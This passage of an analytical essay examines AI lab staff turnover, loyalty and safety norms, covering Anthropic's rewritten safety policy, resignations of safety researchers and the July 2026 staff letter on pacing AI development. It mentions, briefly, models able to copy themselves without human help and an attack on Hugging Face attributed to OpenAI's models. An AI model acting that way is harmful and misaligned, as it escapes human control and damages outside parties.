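Rival labs have hired away even founders, who should be the hardest people to lure because they chose the mission and usually own a large part of the company. Thinking Machines, the lab Murati started after leaving OpenAI, raised about $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion. Within a year it had lost four co-founders. Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in late 2025. In January 2026 Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI, along with Sam Schoenholz of the founding team.

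The January departures were bitter. Murati reportedly told staff she had dismissed Zoph for "unethical conduct". Simo told OpenAI's staff that Zoph had been dismissed only after telling Murati he was thinking of leaving, and that OpenAI did "not share these concerns". None of the parties gave an on-the-record account to Kahn and Goldman (2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*), so it is unclear who was right.

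Kahn and Goldman suggest several reasons for the losses. Established labs could pay more cash, offered shares that staff might sell sooner, and had more of the chips that researchers need for experiments. Some people at Thinking Machines were also frustrated by its unclear product plans. An anonymous former OpenAI researcher, now outside both companies but in touch with OpenAI employees, said the moves had "more to do with money than otherwise". This person also suggested that Simo had wanted to damage the start-up's fundraising, which would make the hires worth more to OpenAI than the researchers' work alone.

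The fourth co-founder, Lilian Weng, left in July 2026. She said the role was affecting her health and that she wanted a more focused job. Days later, according to Axios, The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on AI systems that help improve their successors.

OpenAI did not keep everyone it had won back. In June, Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) listed another departure by Zoph as unexplained, and Metz was at Meta by August. Onlookers joked that Metz had been waiting for his shares to vest. If OpenAI had given him a standard four-year grant under its new rule, he would have kept about 15% of it after seven months, compared with nothing under a 12-month cliff. But nobody has reported his terms at either company, and he has not said why he moved.

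Known departures from xAI in late 2025 included the heads of legal affairs, finance, engineering and the social network X. One legal executive announced their departure with a picture of a man shovelling coal. HR Grapevine links the company's difficulties partly to the long hours that Musk expects, which faster vesting does not address.

Google lost people who had spent much of their careers there. Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, left for OpenAI in June 2026, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic within a day of him. Two more AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed Jumper. Nolan reports that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and an employee for 27 years, left in August with three well-known colleagues to found a start-up.

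Pay alone does not convincingly explain some of these moves. Google had reassigned most of the original AlphaFold authors during the preceding year, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*, so Jumper's former colleagues were no longer doing the work that had made them famous. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) notes that Google's newest model was also months late and that several employees said publicly that they had resigned over the company's April agreement with the Pentagon. A larger grant would not have addressed their objection to the agreement.

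### Are people hired for money less loyal?

Altman's contrast between missionaries and mercenaries implies that people who joined a lab for its mission will refuse higher offers that people who joined for money would accept. Amodei's reported worry about Anthropic's newer recruits rests on the same idea. It is plausible, since a researcher who compares only pay has no reason to refuse a higher offer, and commitment to the mission provides one.

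The cases fit the prediction unevenly. Knight, Verma and Metz left Meta or OpenAI soon after expensive recruiting efforts, but it is not known whether they had joined for the pay. The co-founders of Thinking Machines had joined a new lab with no products, which suggests they believed in it, yet four left within a year. Dean stayed at one company for 27 years while it made him rich. Tom's Hardware's *Despite $2M salaries, Meta can't keep AI staff* relays an investor's claim that people were turning down more than $2 million a year from Meta, but he had heard of about three cases, and those people may have had equally good offers elsewhere.

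Rising share prices also make the two motives hard to separate among people who stay. A researcher may even change employers because of a mission, if she thinks her lab has abandoned it or another will pursue it better. Testing Altman's claim would require asking recruits why they were joining, following them for several years, and comparing people who had similar amounts to lose. The labs could do this with their own records, but no such study seems to have been published.

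The episode supports only the narrower conclusion that large offers persuaded some excellent researchers to switch labs but did not reliably keep them there. Researchers have told Axios that they also care about computing power, a say in what the lab builds and the freedom to follow their own approach. Some expect their bargaining power to fall once AI systems do more of the research, which gives even a committed person a reason to take the money now.

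Willingness to stay is the wrong measure of whether employees will uphold a safety norm. Someone who joined for the money, and has $30 million and plenty of other offers, may be ready to refuse an order, while someone committed to the mission may convince herself to accept a shorter safety test because she believes the mission requires the lab to win.

### What frequent moves do to shared norms

Researchers who change labs bring technical knowledge, and Axios also mentions their judgement about which ideas to pursue and their experience of running enormous experiments. They bring habits too, such as how long they think a test should take and which odd results they refuse to ignore. Constant movement between labs could therefore weaken a careful lab's norms or spread them to less careful labs.

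A simple example with two labs of equal size shows how both can happen. At the first, 60% of the staff would object if a manager shortened a safety test, and at the second 20% would. Each year, a randomly chosen fifth of each lab's staff moves to the other lab. The shares are 52% and 28% after one year and about 47% and 33% after two, and they continue to converge on 40%.

If the norm survives only where most people uphold it, swapping staff does harm, because the first lab loses its majority in the second year and the second lab never gains one. But suppose that one determined person on a team of five is enough to stop a shortened test. The chance that a randomly chosen team includes such a person starts at 99% at the first lab and 67% at the second. After a year of swapping, it has fallen only to about 97% at the first and has risen to 81% at the second.

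Which case applies depends on how a lab makes its decisions. If a written rule lets any tester hold up a release, even a single newcomer is useful. If decisions depend on the mood of the team, a newcomer who objects in her second month may look naive. The calculation also assumes that people keep their views after they move, which is optimistic, because a newcomer has a reputation to establish and most of her grant has yet to vest.

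People who move in groups may keep their habits better. Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz went to OpenAI together, with Metz and Schoenholz reporting to Zoph, and Jumper's colleagues followed him to Anthropic. Such a group brings its own idea of careful work and needs less approval from its new colleagues. The team left behind may find its habits harder to keep. If the engineer's team had kept a two-week test as an unwritten custom, and the three people who remembered why the second week mattered left together, their replacements would be working to a deadline and see no obvious purpose in the custom.

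Movement between labs might also weaken the argument that a rival is about to release and will not wait, because an engineer can ask a former colleague at the rival whether the rumour is plausible. The colleague may not be free to answer, because labs guard their plans more closely when staff move often, and lawsuits make them more careful still. Apple, which has lost more than 400 people to OpenAI, is suing the company, alleging that it used internal Apple codenames to draw confidential information out of job candidates.

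## Anthropic: high retention and a rewritten safety policy

Anthropic had the best retention figures of the large labs after the hiring contest, including 80% of recruits staying at least two years. In February 2026 it withdrew the best-known promise in its safety policy, which was to stop building more capable models whenever it could not make them safe enough. If committed staff protect safety norms at any lab, one would expect them to do so at Anthropic.

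### How Anthropic wins commitment

The company's founders were OpenAI executives who left because they were worried about commercialisation, according to Business Today's *Anthropic's head of AI safety Mrinank Sharma resigns* (2026). Early recruits were therefore joining leaders who had given up good jobs over a principle, which is better evidence of integrity than most employers can offer. The founding story probably also attracted people who wanted to work on very capable AI but thought the leading lab was handling it badly.

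Anthropic's safety promises helped to recruit such people. When Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, suggested this in 2026, Anthropic employee Drake Thomas agreed that the safety policy had "definitely played some role", though he thought talk of not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities had mattered more. Their exchange appears in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critique by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. In Rousseau's terms, these assurances became part of the psychological contract of anyone who joined because of them.

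SignalFire's 2025 report, based on what employees say, credited Anthropic's retention partly to researchers' autonomy and a culture of open argument. The dispute over the safety policy is firmer evidence of open argument. Thomas said that staff could follow early discussion of a new policy from January 2025 and could read drafts for at least three months before it was published. He then defended the policy publicly under his own name, but said he had three significant complaints about it.

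Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy at Anthropic, notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that many employees also have friends in the wider AI safety community. Staff therefore have to defend the company's conduct to people whose opinion they value. These friendships also make it harder to find an independent reviewer, because Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing.

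In a podcast interview in the summer of 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic would not match Meta's offers to individual employees, because that would be unfair to equally able colleagues whom Meta had not happened to approach. Unlike OpenAI's selective bonuses, this rule gives staff no reason to seek outside offers, but it means Anthropic loses anyone for whom the money is decisive. Those who turned Meta down gave up something to stay, but they also kept their Anthropic shares.

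### Other explanations for the low turnover

Those shares may explain much of Anthropic's high retention, because a rival has to pay more to replace unvested shares as their price rises. Anthropic (2026) announced a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, so many of its staff must have had a lot to lose by leaving.

But OpenAI's value was also multiplying in 2023 and 2024, and only 67% of its recruits stayed for two years. A rising share price can explain the retention gap only if Anthropic's recruits held larger stakes or expected a steeper rise. Both are possible, and early recruits at a small company usually get a larger share of it.

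SignalFire compared people two years after they joined, so Anthropic's high retention isn't merely a result of most of its staff having only just arrived. New labs can also lose people quickly, and Thinking Machines lost four co-founders within a year. Being young may still have helped Anthropic, because people who join a company of a few hundred know its founders personally, and Mayer and colleagues would expect that to strengthen their judgement of the founders' benevolence.

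The success of Anthropic's models explains recent figures better than early ones. For much of the period SignalFire measured, OpenAI's models had the stronger reputation. By early 2026, Mowshowitz could describe Anthropic's coding tool and its model Claude Opus 4.6 as "very clearly the frontier". An ambitious researcher then had good reason to join whether or not she cared about the mission, which would help explain why Zeki found 22 hires for every departure in 2025.

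Belief in the mission therefore probably explains some of Anthropic's early lead in retention, while shares and success have become more important since. Departures after the stock-market listing reported in November 2026 could test this, but any wave may not come until 2027, because companies usually bar staff from selling shares for some months after a listing.

### What the old policy promised

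Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level had rules for protecting models from theft and for releasing them. Anthropic placed its models of the time at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to operate and copy themselves without human help.

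Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models became more capable faster than it could put the required safeguards in place. In a footnote, it rejected the argument that rivals would go ahead anyway. It would not treat the fact that other companies' language models were already dangerous as a reason to lower its own standard, since that would encourage a "race to the bottom".

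Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government, said the company was "unilaterally adopting" the policy and called the pause perhaps its most notable feature. Version 2.1, published as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* shows that outside researchers understood it the same way.

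By then the policy did contain a real loophole. Mowshowitz quotes a clause from version 2 under which Anthropic "might lower its Required Safeguards", but only if a rival had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would also have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

The policy had some effect on Anthropic's behaviour. In May 2025 the company applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model even though it could not tell whether the model had crossed the threshold for them. The safeguards included classifiers, which are filters that block requests for help with chemical or biological weapons. According to Karnofsky, researchers prioritised this work largely because of the policy, and it also needed help from busy people in many departments, including those who dealt with customers the filters had wrongly blocked. He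 doubts that Anthropic would have achieved the same protection without something like the policy. This is good evidence that a written norm and willing staff can reinforce each other, although the company says the burden was reasonable.

The 2023 policy had committed Anthropic to defining ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Nine months after activating its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic described its higher safety levels as "largely undefined". Commercial cost alone can't explain the lapse, because a company doesn't have to stop training anything to write a definition. The work had also proved harder than expected.

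### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations alone. Its remaining promises to delay depend on its competitors, and they apply only to "highly capable" models, for example one that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one:

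| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All its close competitors have strong safeguards | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last row does not appear in the policy but follows from the other two. It also describes the situation in which competition puts the most pressure on a lab.

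The new policy also changes how Anthropic handles uncertainty. In May 2025, Anthropic did not know whether its model was dangerous, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. Under version 3.0, a promise to delay applies only if the company has "clear evidence" that it is ahead or "strong evidence" that all its close competitors are careful. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack this information and have to use its judgement. Labs guard such information closely, so the company will usually be free to proceed when it is in doubt.

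Anthropic took on other duties in exchange. It must publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months and a set of safety goals against which it will grade itself. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Staff with regular clearance can read the unredacted report. Staff can also report breaches anonymously, and Anthropic may not use non-disparagement clauses to stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

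An employee who wants to object therefore has plenty of information and some protection, but she no longer has a rule that required the company to stop. She now has to persuade her leaders that a model's risks outweigh its benefits, and the chief executive and one other officer normally make that judgement.

Anthropic has revised the policy more often since version 3.0. It made four revisions in the first 29 months, including that one, and the change log in the July edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more in less than five months. Many of these may be small corrections, but staff have to keep checking what the current rule is.

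### The case for the change

Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, its tests could no longer show that a model was safe but could not show that it was dangerous either, which made it hard to persuade governments or competitors to act. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, one company could not meet the highest standards by itself. The research organisation RAND, for instance, considers the strongest level of protection against theft by states "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher levels loosely enough to pass, but it thought that would go against the policy's purpose.

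Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, made the competitive argument more bluntly, telling TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Futurism. If only the careful labs stopped, careless ones would set the pace of development, and the careful labs could no longer study the most capable systems.

Karnofsky makes a stronger case, arguing that the old promise was damaging safety work even though the company had never had to pause. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well cross the next thresholds within two years. Meeting the standards those thresholds implied could have meant pausing for years, and everyone involved in judging a model knew it. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the dangerous abilities. He does not think the company made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

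His argument also applies to the engineer with the three-day deadline. If reporting her worrying result would shut down the company, her colleagues have a strong reason to blame it on a mistake in her setup. They might judge it more honestly if the consequence were milder. But this is an argument for softening the penalty for a bad result, and Anthropic removed the penalty altogether whenever a careless rival is close behind.

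Karnofsky also thinks the old policy misdirected effort. Staff worked hard to limit how fast data could leave the company's network, which makes a model harder to steal, but he worries that they neglected dull, general security improvements. He prefers ambitious but achievable goals, and gives the example of a runner who does better chasing a personal best than a world record.

Karnofsky is not a neutral judge. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* pointed out that Amodei stood to become a billionaire when Anthropic listed its shares, as did Karnofsky through his marriage to Daniela Amodei, the company's president. This financial interest is a good reason to want independent evidence of the pressure he describes, although admitting to that pressure doesn't make Anthropic look good.

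### The charge of a broken promise

Most informed critics do not think Anthropic should have paused merely because it once said it would. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks the old policy was unworkable and the company was right to drop it. But he also thinks Anthropic benefited from the promise and should answer for breaking it. He says its employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, as Odysseus had himself bound so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

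When someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read it. After the rewrite, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy stated the conditions, not that they would never change. That explanation fits his original words, but someone deciding whether to trust Anthropic would hardly have guessed that the company might change the conditions before they were met.

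Karnofsky points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and says he never expected changes to such a new kind of document to be limited to details. In the LessWrong discussion, he also asked who had made important plans because of the promise, since he had seen few specific cases. The best answer so far came from Thomas, an Anthropic employee, who admitted that many employees, including himself, had presented the commitments as "much more ironclad" than they proved to be. He called this poor judgement that deserved criticism.

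The timing makes the complaint more serious. Karnofsky began pushing for a change in February 2025, and staff were discussing one earlier. At the end of March, Anthropic issued version 2.1 of its safety policy with the public commitment still in its opening lines. A recruit who read it that spring could not have known that people inside were already working to replace it. The debate concerned a promise that attracted recruits, though companies aren't obliged to publish every internal debate.

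Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it needed to break the old rule. He concludes that its remaining commitments are only statements of intent, and that outsiders must decide whether they trust the leaders' judgement. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, liked the plans for more openness about risk but worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

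Another objection is that a company that loosens its own safety framework might also loosen its legal duties, because California and New York require developers to publish such frameworks and follow them. Anthropic responds that it meets those requirements through a separate compliance document.

### Mrinank Sharma's resignation

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, left on 9 February 2026, 15 days before the new policy took effect. He had joined in August 2023, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*. He would count as retained in any two-year retention figure because he stayed for two and a half years.

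In a letter he posted on X, Sharma wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He said he had noticed this in himself and in the organisation, where people "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He also warned that the world was in peril not only from AI or biological weapons.

He did not say who applied the pressures, what they had led anyone to do, or whether they had weakened any safety test or rule. Futurism called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics". Gizmodo found that he explained the wider peril only in a footnote about a "poly-crisis". PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* reported that he also praised Anthropic at some length. He planned to study poetry.

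Sharma may well have read drafts of the new policy, since they circulated widely. But the passages of his letter that reporters quoted do not mention it, and the timing alone does not show that the policy influenced him. A contract may have limited what he could say about unreleased work, although Anthropic had been removing non-disparagement terms since 2024. His letter is evidence that one senior safety researcher felt his values were under strain at a company known for its mission, but it does not identify a norm that anyone broke.

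### Whether commitment defends a norm or helps to revise it

People who joined a lab because of its safety promises have good reason to defend them. They know why a rule exists, notice when someone bends it, and lose something they value if the lab drops it. Hirschman's theory suggests that loyalty also keeps them at the lab long enough to argue. The work on classifiers fits this account, and Karnofsky hopes it will hold in the future. He does not expect a policy's wording to force a company to behave well, and relies instead on "truly bought-in employees" who act in its spirit.

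The opposing argument is that committed employees are easier to persuade. They trust the people proposing a revision, so they take it as an honest response to new facts, while a stranger might suspect an excuse. If they are attached to the mission, they see the policy as only a means to it, and giving up a rule to keep the company in the race can feel like loyalty. Anthropic's staff also had a year to get used to the idea, while outsiders learned of it in a day.

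Both groups could be reasonable. Suppose that sincere leaders in Anthropic's position would make such a revision half the time and opportunistic leaders 90% of the time. An employee who was 95% sure that her leaders were sincere should now be 91% sure. An outsider who was 60% sure should now be 45% sure. It would take five such revisions to bring the employee from 95% to about 50%. High trust therefore makes her slow to recognise a pattern, even though she responds sensibly to each revision.

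Staff may also have accepted the change because they found the arguments convincing. Habryka has little trust in Anthropic's leaders but still thought the old policy had to be dropped, so an employee could reach the same view without deferring to anyone. Thomas felt something like "mourning or grief" for the first version but considered the new one an improvement.

An experiment could help separate these explanations. Researchers could show employees at several labs a similar revision, telling half of them that it came from Anthropic and the other half that it came from OpenAI. If Anthropic's staff approved of it only when they thought it was their own company's, their approval would depend largely on trust in the people revising the policy. If they judged it the same way under either name, they would be responding to its content.

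Anthropic's drafts and comments from 2025 would show whether the most committed employees objected and whether their objections changed anything. Departure figures for safety staff before and after February 2026 would also help, if they accounted for unvested shares. A single case, such as Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026, can't establish a trend.

The hardest evidence to get would come from a decision that put Anthropic at a disadvantage. Anthropic paused some training for weeks in the summer of 2026 after incidents in its own tests, but the old policy might have required a pause of months or years. If it one day has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot show that the model is safe, its remaining promise will require it to wait while competitors catch up. Its staff would then have to decide whether to hold their leaders to that promise or accept another revision.

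## The staff letter of July 2026 and the public resignations

Under its revised policy, Anthropic promises to delay a dangerous model only if the company is clearly ahead or its close rivals are equally careful. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of Anthropic and its competitors asked the American government to help make it possible for all the labs to slow down together. One signatory, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic six weeks later because he thought the labs were acting irresponsibly. Most of the colleagues who publicly agreed with him stayed.

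### What the signatories asked for

The statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), is a few sentences long. Its signatories warn that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, with models doing much of the work of building their successors, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They say that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They ask only for American backing of an international project to build the "technical and governance tools" that deliberate pacing would require.

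They do not say what those tools would be. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) cites experts who say the labs want neutral, government-backed rules with some way to verify that every company is slowing down.

The signatories wanted the option of a pause, but some reports made their request sound stronger. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported that staff had urged the government to slow AI development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

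People with different opinions could therefore sign. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one. David Clyde of OpenAI was afraid of every future he could foresee without a negotiated slowdown soon. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz admired this breadth, because people could support developing the ability to slow down without agreeing on when to use it. For the same reason, a signature reveals little about what the signer would accept at their own lab.

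Some of the comments signatories published beside their names are more informative. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not consider the current pace dangerous yet, but said he had seen how it "puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety". Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, thought competition was forcing all the labs to minimise their work on catastrophic risks. Neither named a specific test or rule that had suffered. But both are current employees writing under their own names, so their comments are better evidence of competitive pressure than most anonymous remarks to reporters.

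### Who signed

*More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, by Rachel Metz and Shirin Ghaffary, reports that employees of nearly a dozen companies signed the letter. A copy of the launch-day list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 named or anonymous entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The software developer Simon Willison soon quoted a total of 1,324, and it later reached 1,386. After OpenAI dismissed them in October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which put the number of OpenAI signatories to the July letter at 394.

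Mowshowitz reproduces a comparison by Andrew Trask of the signatures on the evening of 28 July with the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn. Adding the later OpenAI figure gives:

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 28 July | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI, 28 July | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| OpenAI, later count | 394 | 10,473 | 3.8% |
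| Google and DeepMind, 28 July | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough. OpenAI had only about 4,000 employees at the end of 2025, so the LinkedIn figure may include many people who were not on its staff. If it did employ 6,000 people by July, 394 signatures would be 6.6% of them. Google's share probably overstates the share at DeepMind, because the signatories included people from Google Cloud and other parts of the company. There is no comparable figure for Meta's AI division.

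Even with generous corrections, only a small minority of staff signed the July 2026 letter. In November 2023, when their jobs and shares were at stake, 97% of OpenAI's staff signed the letter demanding Altman's return. The 2026 signatories included many senior people, among them Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. They also included recruiters, salespeople and a content producer, who would rarely see a safety test. Mowshowitz noticed that SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, was missing.

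### What a joint letter can do that one employee cannot

If an engineer given three days to finish a test objects alone, her manager knows whom to blame. But if 394 people sign a letter and the company is willing to punish five of them, the average signatory has a 1.3% chance of being punished. Organisers and the best-known critics still take a larger risk, because the company can choose whom to punish.

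Because the letter came from staff at several companies, it could also address the objection that competitors won't wait, which an engineer will hear if she asks her own lab to do so. The signatories accepted that no lab could slow down alone and asked for something that would bind their competitors too. An earlier letter by Google and OpenAI employees about military AI used similar reasoning. Its signatories accused officials of dividing the companies by making each fear that the other would give in, and wrote, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand."

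Whether such knowledge is enough depends on what the labs want. Suppose there are two labs, and a lab values the possible outcomes as follows:

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This lab slows | 4 | 0 |
| This lab races | 3 | 2 |

If the lab thinks its rival will slow with probability *p*, it can expect 4*p* from slowing and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, from racing. Slowing is better when *p* is above two thirds. A letter that raises the lab's confidence from 50% to 70% could therefore change its decision, even without a treaty or an inspector.

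But if racing ahead of a slower rival is worth 5 to the lab, racing gives it 3*p* + 2, which is more than 4*p* even when the lab is certain that its rival will slow. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used that name for the labs' situation. In this case, knowing that everyone would prefer to slow down together does not help, so the labs need a way to detect and punish cheating.

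The signatories seem to have wanted action from both the labs and the government. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, valued the statement because it would create common knowledge that coordination might be necessary, and he hoped the labs would start designing mechanisms themselves. The request to the government makes more sense if promises alone are not enough. Stephanie Chan of Google mentioned another obstacle, antitrust law, which can make it risky for competitors to agree to hold back a product.

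### Signing with the employer's approval

Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI had less need for protection in numbers, because both companies endorsed the statement and those who signed were agreeing with their employer about what the government should do. Amodei and several other Anthropic founders signed it. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped to organise the statement.

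About 82% of the eventual signatures were already on the petition on launch day, so the public endorsements cannot have persuaded most people to sign. Staff may have known their leaders' views earlier, though, since the petition had been circulating inside the companies. Anthropic had also said in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause dangerous AI work.

Signing probably took more courage at Meta. On the day its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed, Mark Zuckerberg told The New York Times that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values". The Next Web quoted these remarks in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Meta declined to comment on the letter, and Google told Bloomberg only that it was committed to developing AI safely.

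The share of signatures was highest at Anthropic, whose chief executive signed. Staff may have felt safer there, but Anthropic also recruits people who worry about AI risk, so one would expect the same pattern even if nobody at any company had feared retaliation. The 267 anonymous signatures are better evidence that some staff feared it. They made up 24% of the launch-day total, compared with six of the 13 signatures (46%) on the "Right to Warn" letter of 2024. Some anonymous signatories may only have wanted to avoid publicity, but a company's endorsement evidently did not make everyone comfortable signing by name.

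The endorsement also drew criticism from Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, who wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." This is partly fair to the chief executives, since a lab can always delay its own model and the statement did not commit anyone to do so. It is less fair to ordinary engineers, who cannot stop their company and, even if they could, would not stop its competitors by doing so. Other critics suspected the large labs of wanting rules that would keep smaller rivals out, or asked why China would wait if American labs slowed down.

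The 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, also lacked the threat to leave that had made the 2023 letter effective. It made a request to a government that did not employ its signatories and announced no consequence if the government refused. That made signing safer but gave the government little reason to fear refusing.

### Two researchers who left

Zoë Hitzig had resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 over its decision to introduce advertising in ChatGPT. In an essay for The New York Times, she argued that people had confided in the chatbot and that advertising built on those conversations could be used to manipulate them. OpenAI could have kept advertisements out of its own product without an international agreement, although competition for revenue would have made that costly.

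Coxon objected to the race itself. He was a 27-year-old British researcher who had spent three years on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from enormous amounts of text. According to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*, he left OpenAI for Anthropic earlier in 2026 because Anthropic had a reputation for taking safety more seriously. He signed the July statement, and a week before he quit he switched from training models to research on making them safer. The change did not relieve his "feeling of impending doom", according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*.

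He announced his resignation on X on 8 September. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* summarises his argument. He said that many people at OpenAI had not understood what was at stake. People at Anthropic had understood, he said, but believed that somebody less careful would build superintelligent AI if they did not. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that a company should not settle in its internal chat. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, his complaint was that the labs' safety work was inadequate to the pressure it was under, not that it was fake.

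In Rousseau's terms, Anthropic's reputation had helped form Coxon's psychological contract. His account is consistent with his colleagues being sincere, and even able, but he rejects the principle they act on. That is enough to undermine trust in their integrity as Mayer and colleagues define it.

Coxon thought the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July had made agreements between American labs more likely, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He also asked researchers whether they were prepared to start training runs without understanding the systems that would result. He did not explain how to get China to accept a ban. Forlini (2026) was therefore only partly right to complain in Fortune that Coxon failed to say what people should do about the danger.

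Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Giving up the shares makes it hard to dismiss his warning as an advertisement for the power of Anthropic's models. It doesn't make his forecast more accurate, and nobody has reported how much the shares were worth or what he kept from his years at OpenAI. If he did join in 2026, Anthropic's initial vesting period must have been shorter than the usual 12 months.

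When Coxon resigned, he addressed the public and the colleagues he was leaving. Mrinank Sharma, by contrast, wrote in *Why I Left Anthropic* that when he left in February he had just wanted to say goodbye honestly and had not expected so many people to read his letter. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), Coxon's thread had 169 million views within five days, about 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI.

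### Support from colleagues who stayed

Evan Hubinger, who had defended Anthropic's old safety policy, said that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the probability above 10%. The Free Press Journal describes this as the risk over the next decade without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown, while paddo gives the period as the current decade. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without such measures. These are personal judgements, and the gap between them shows how little agreement there is on how to calculate the risk.

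Their support made it much harder to describe Coxon as a disgruntled employee who had misunderstood his company. It also shows how widely Anthropic and OpenAI tolerated alarming opinions, at least in September. Coxon, Hubinger and Williams had all signed the July statement. They shared a serious fear and had asked for the same remedy, but they made different decisions about their jobs.

Representatives of Anthropic did not immediately respond to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but Amodei soon answered, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." As paddo points out, their dispute was not mainly about the facts. Both men thought the technology could be catastrophic, but Amodei intended to keep building it.

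### From the letter to Amodei's essay

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned. He proposed placing outside evaluators in the labs, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators without waiting for others. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

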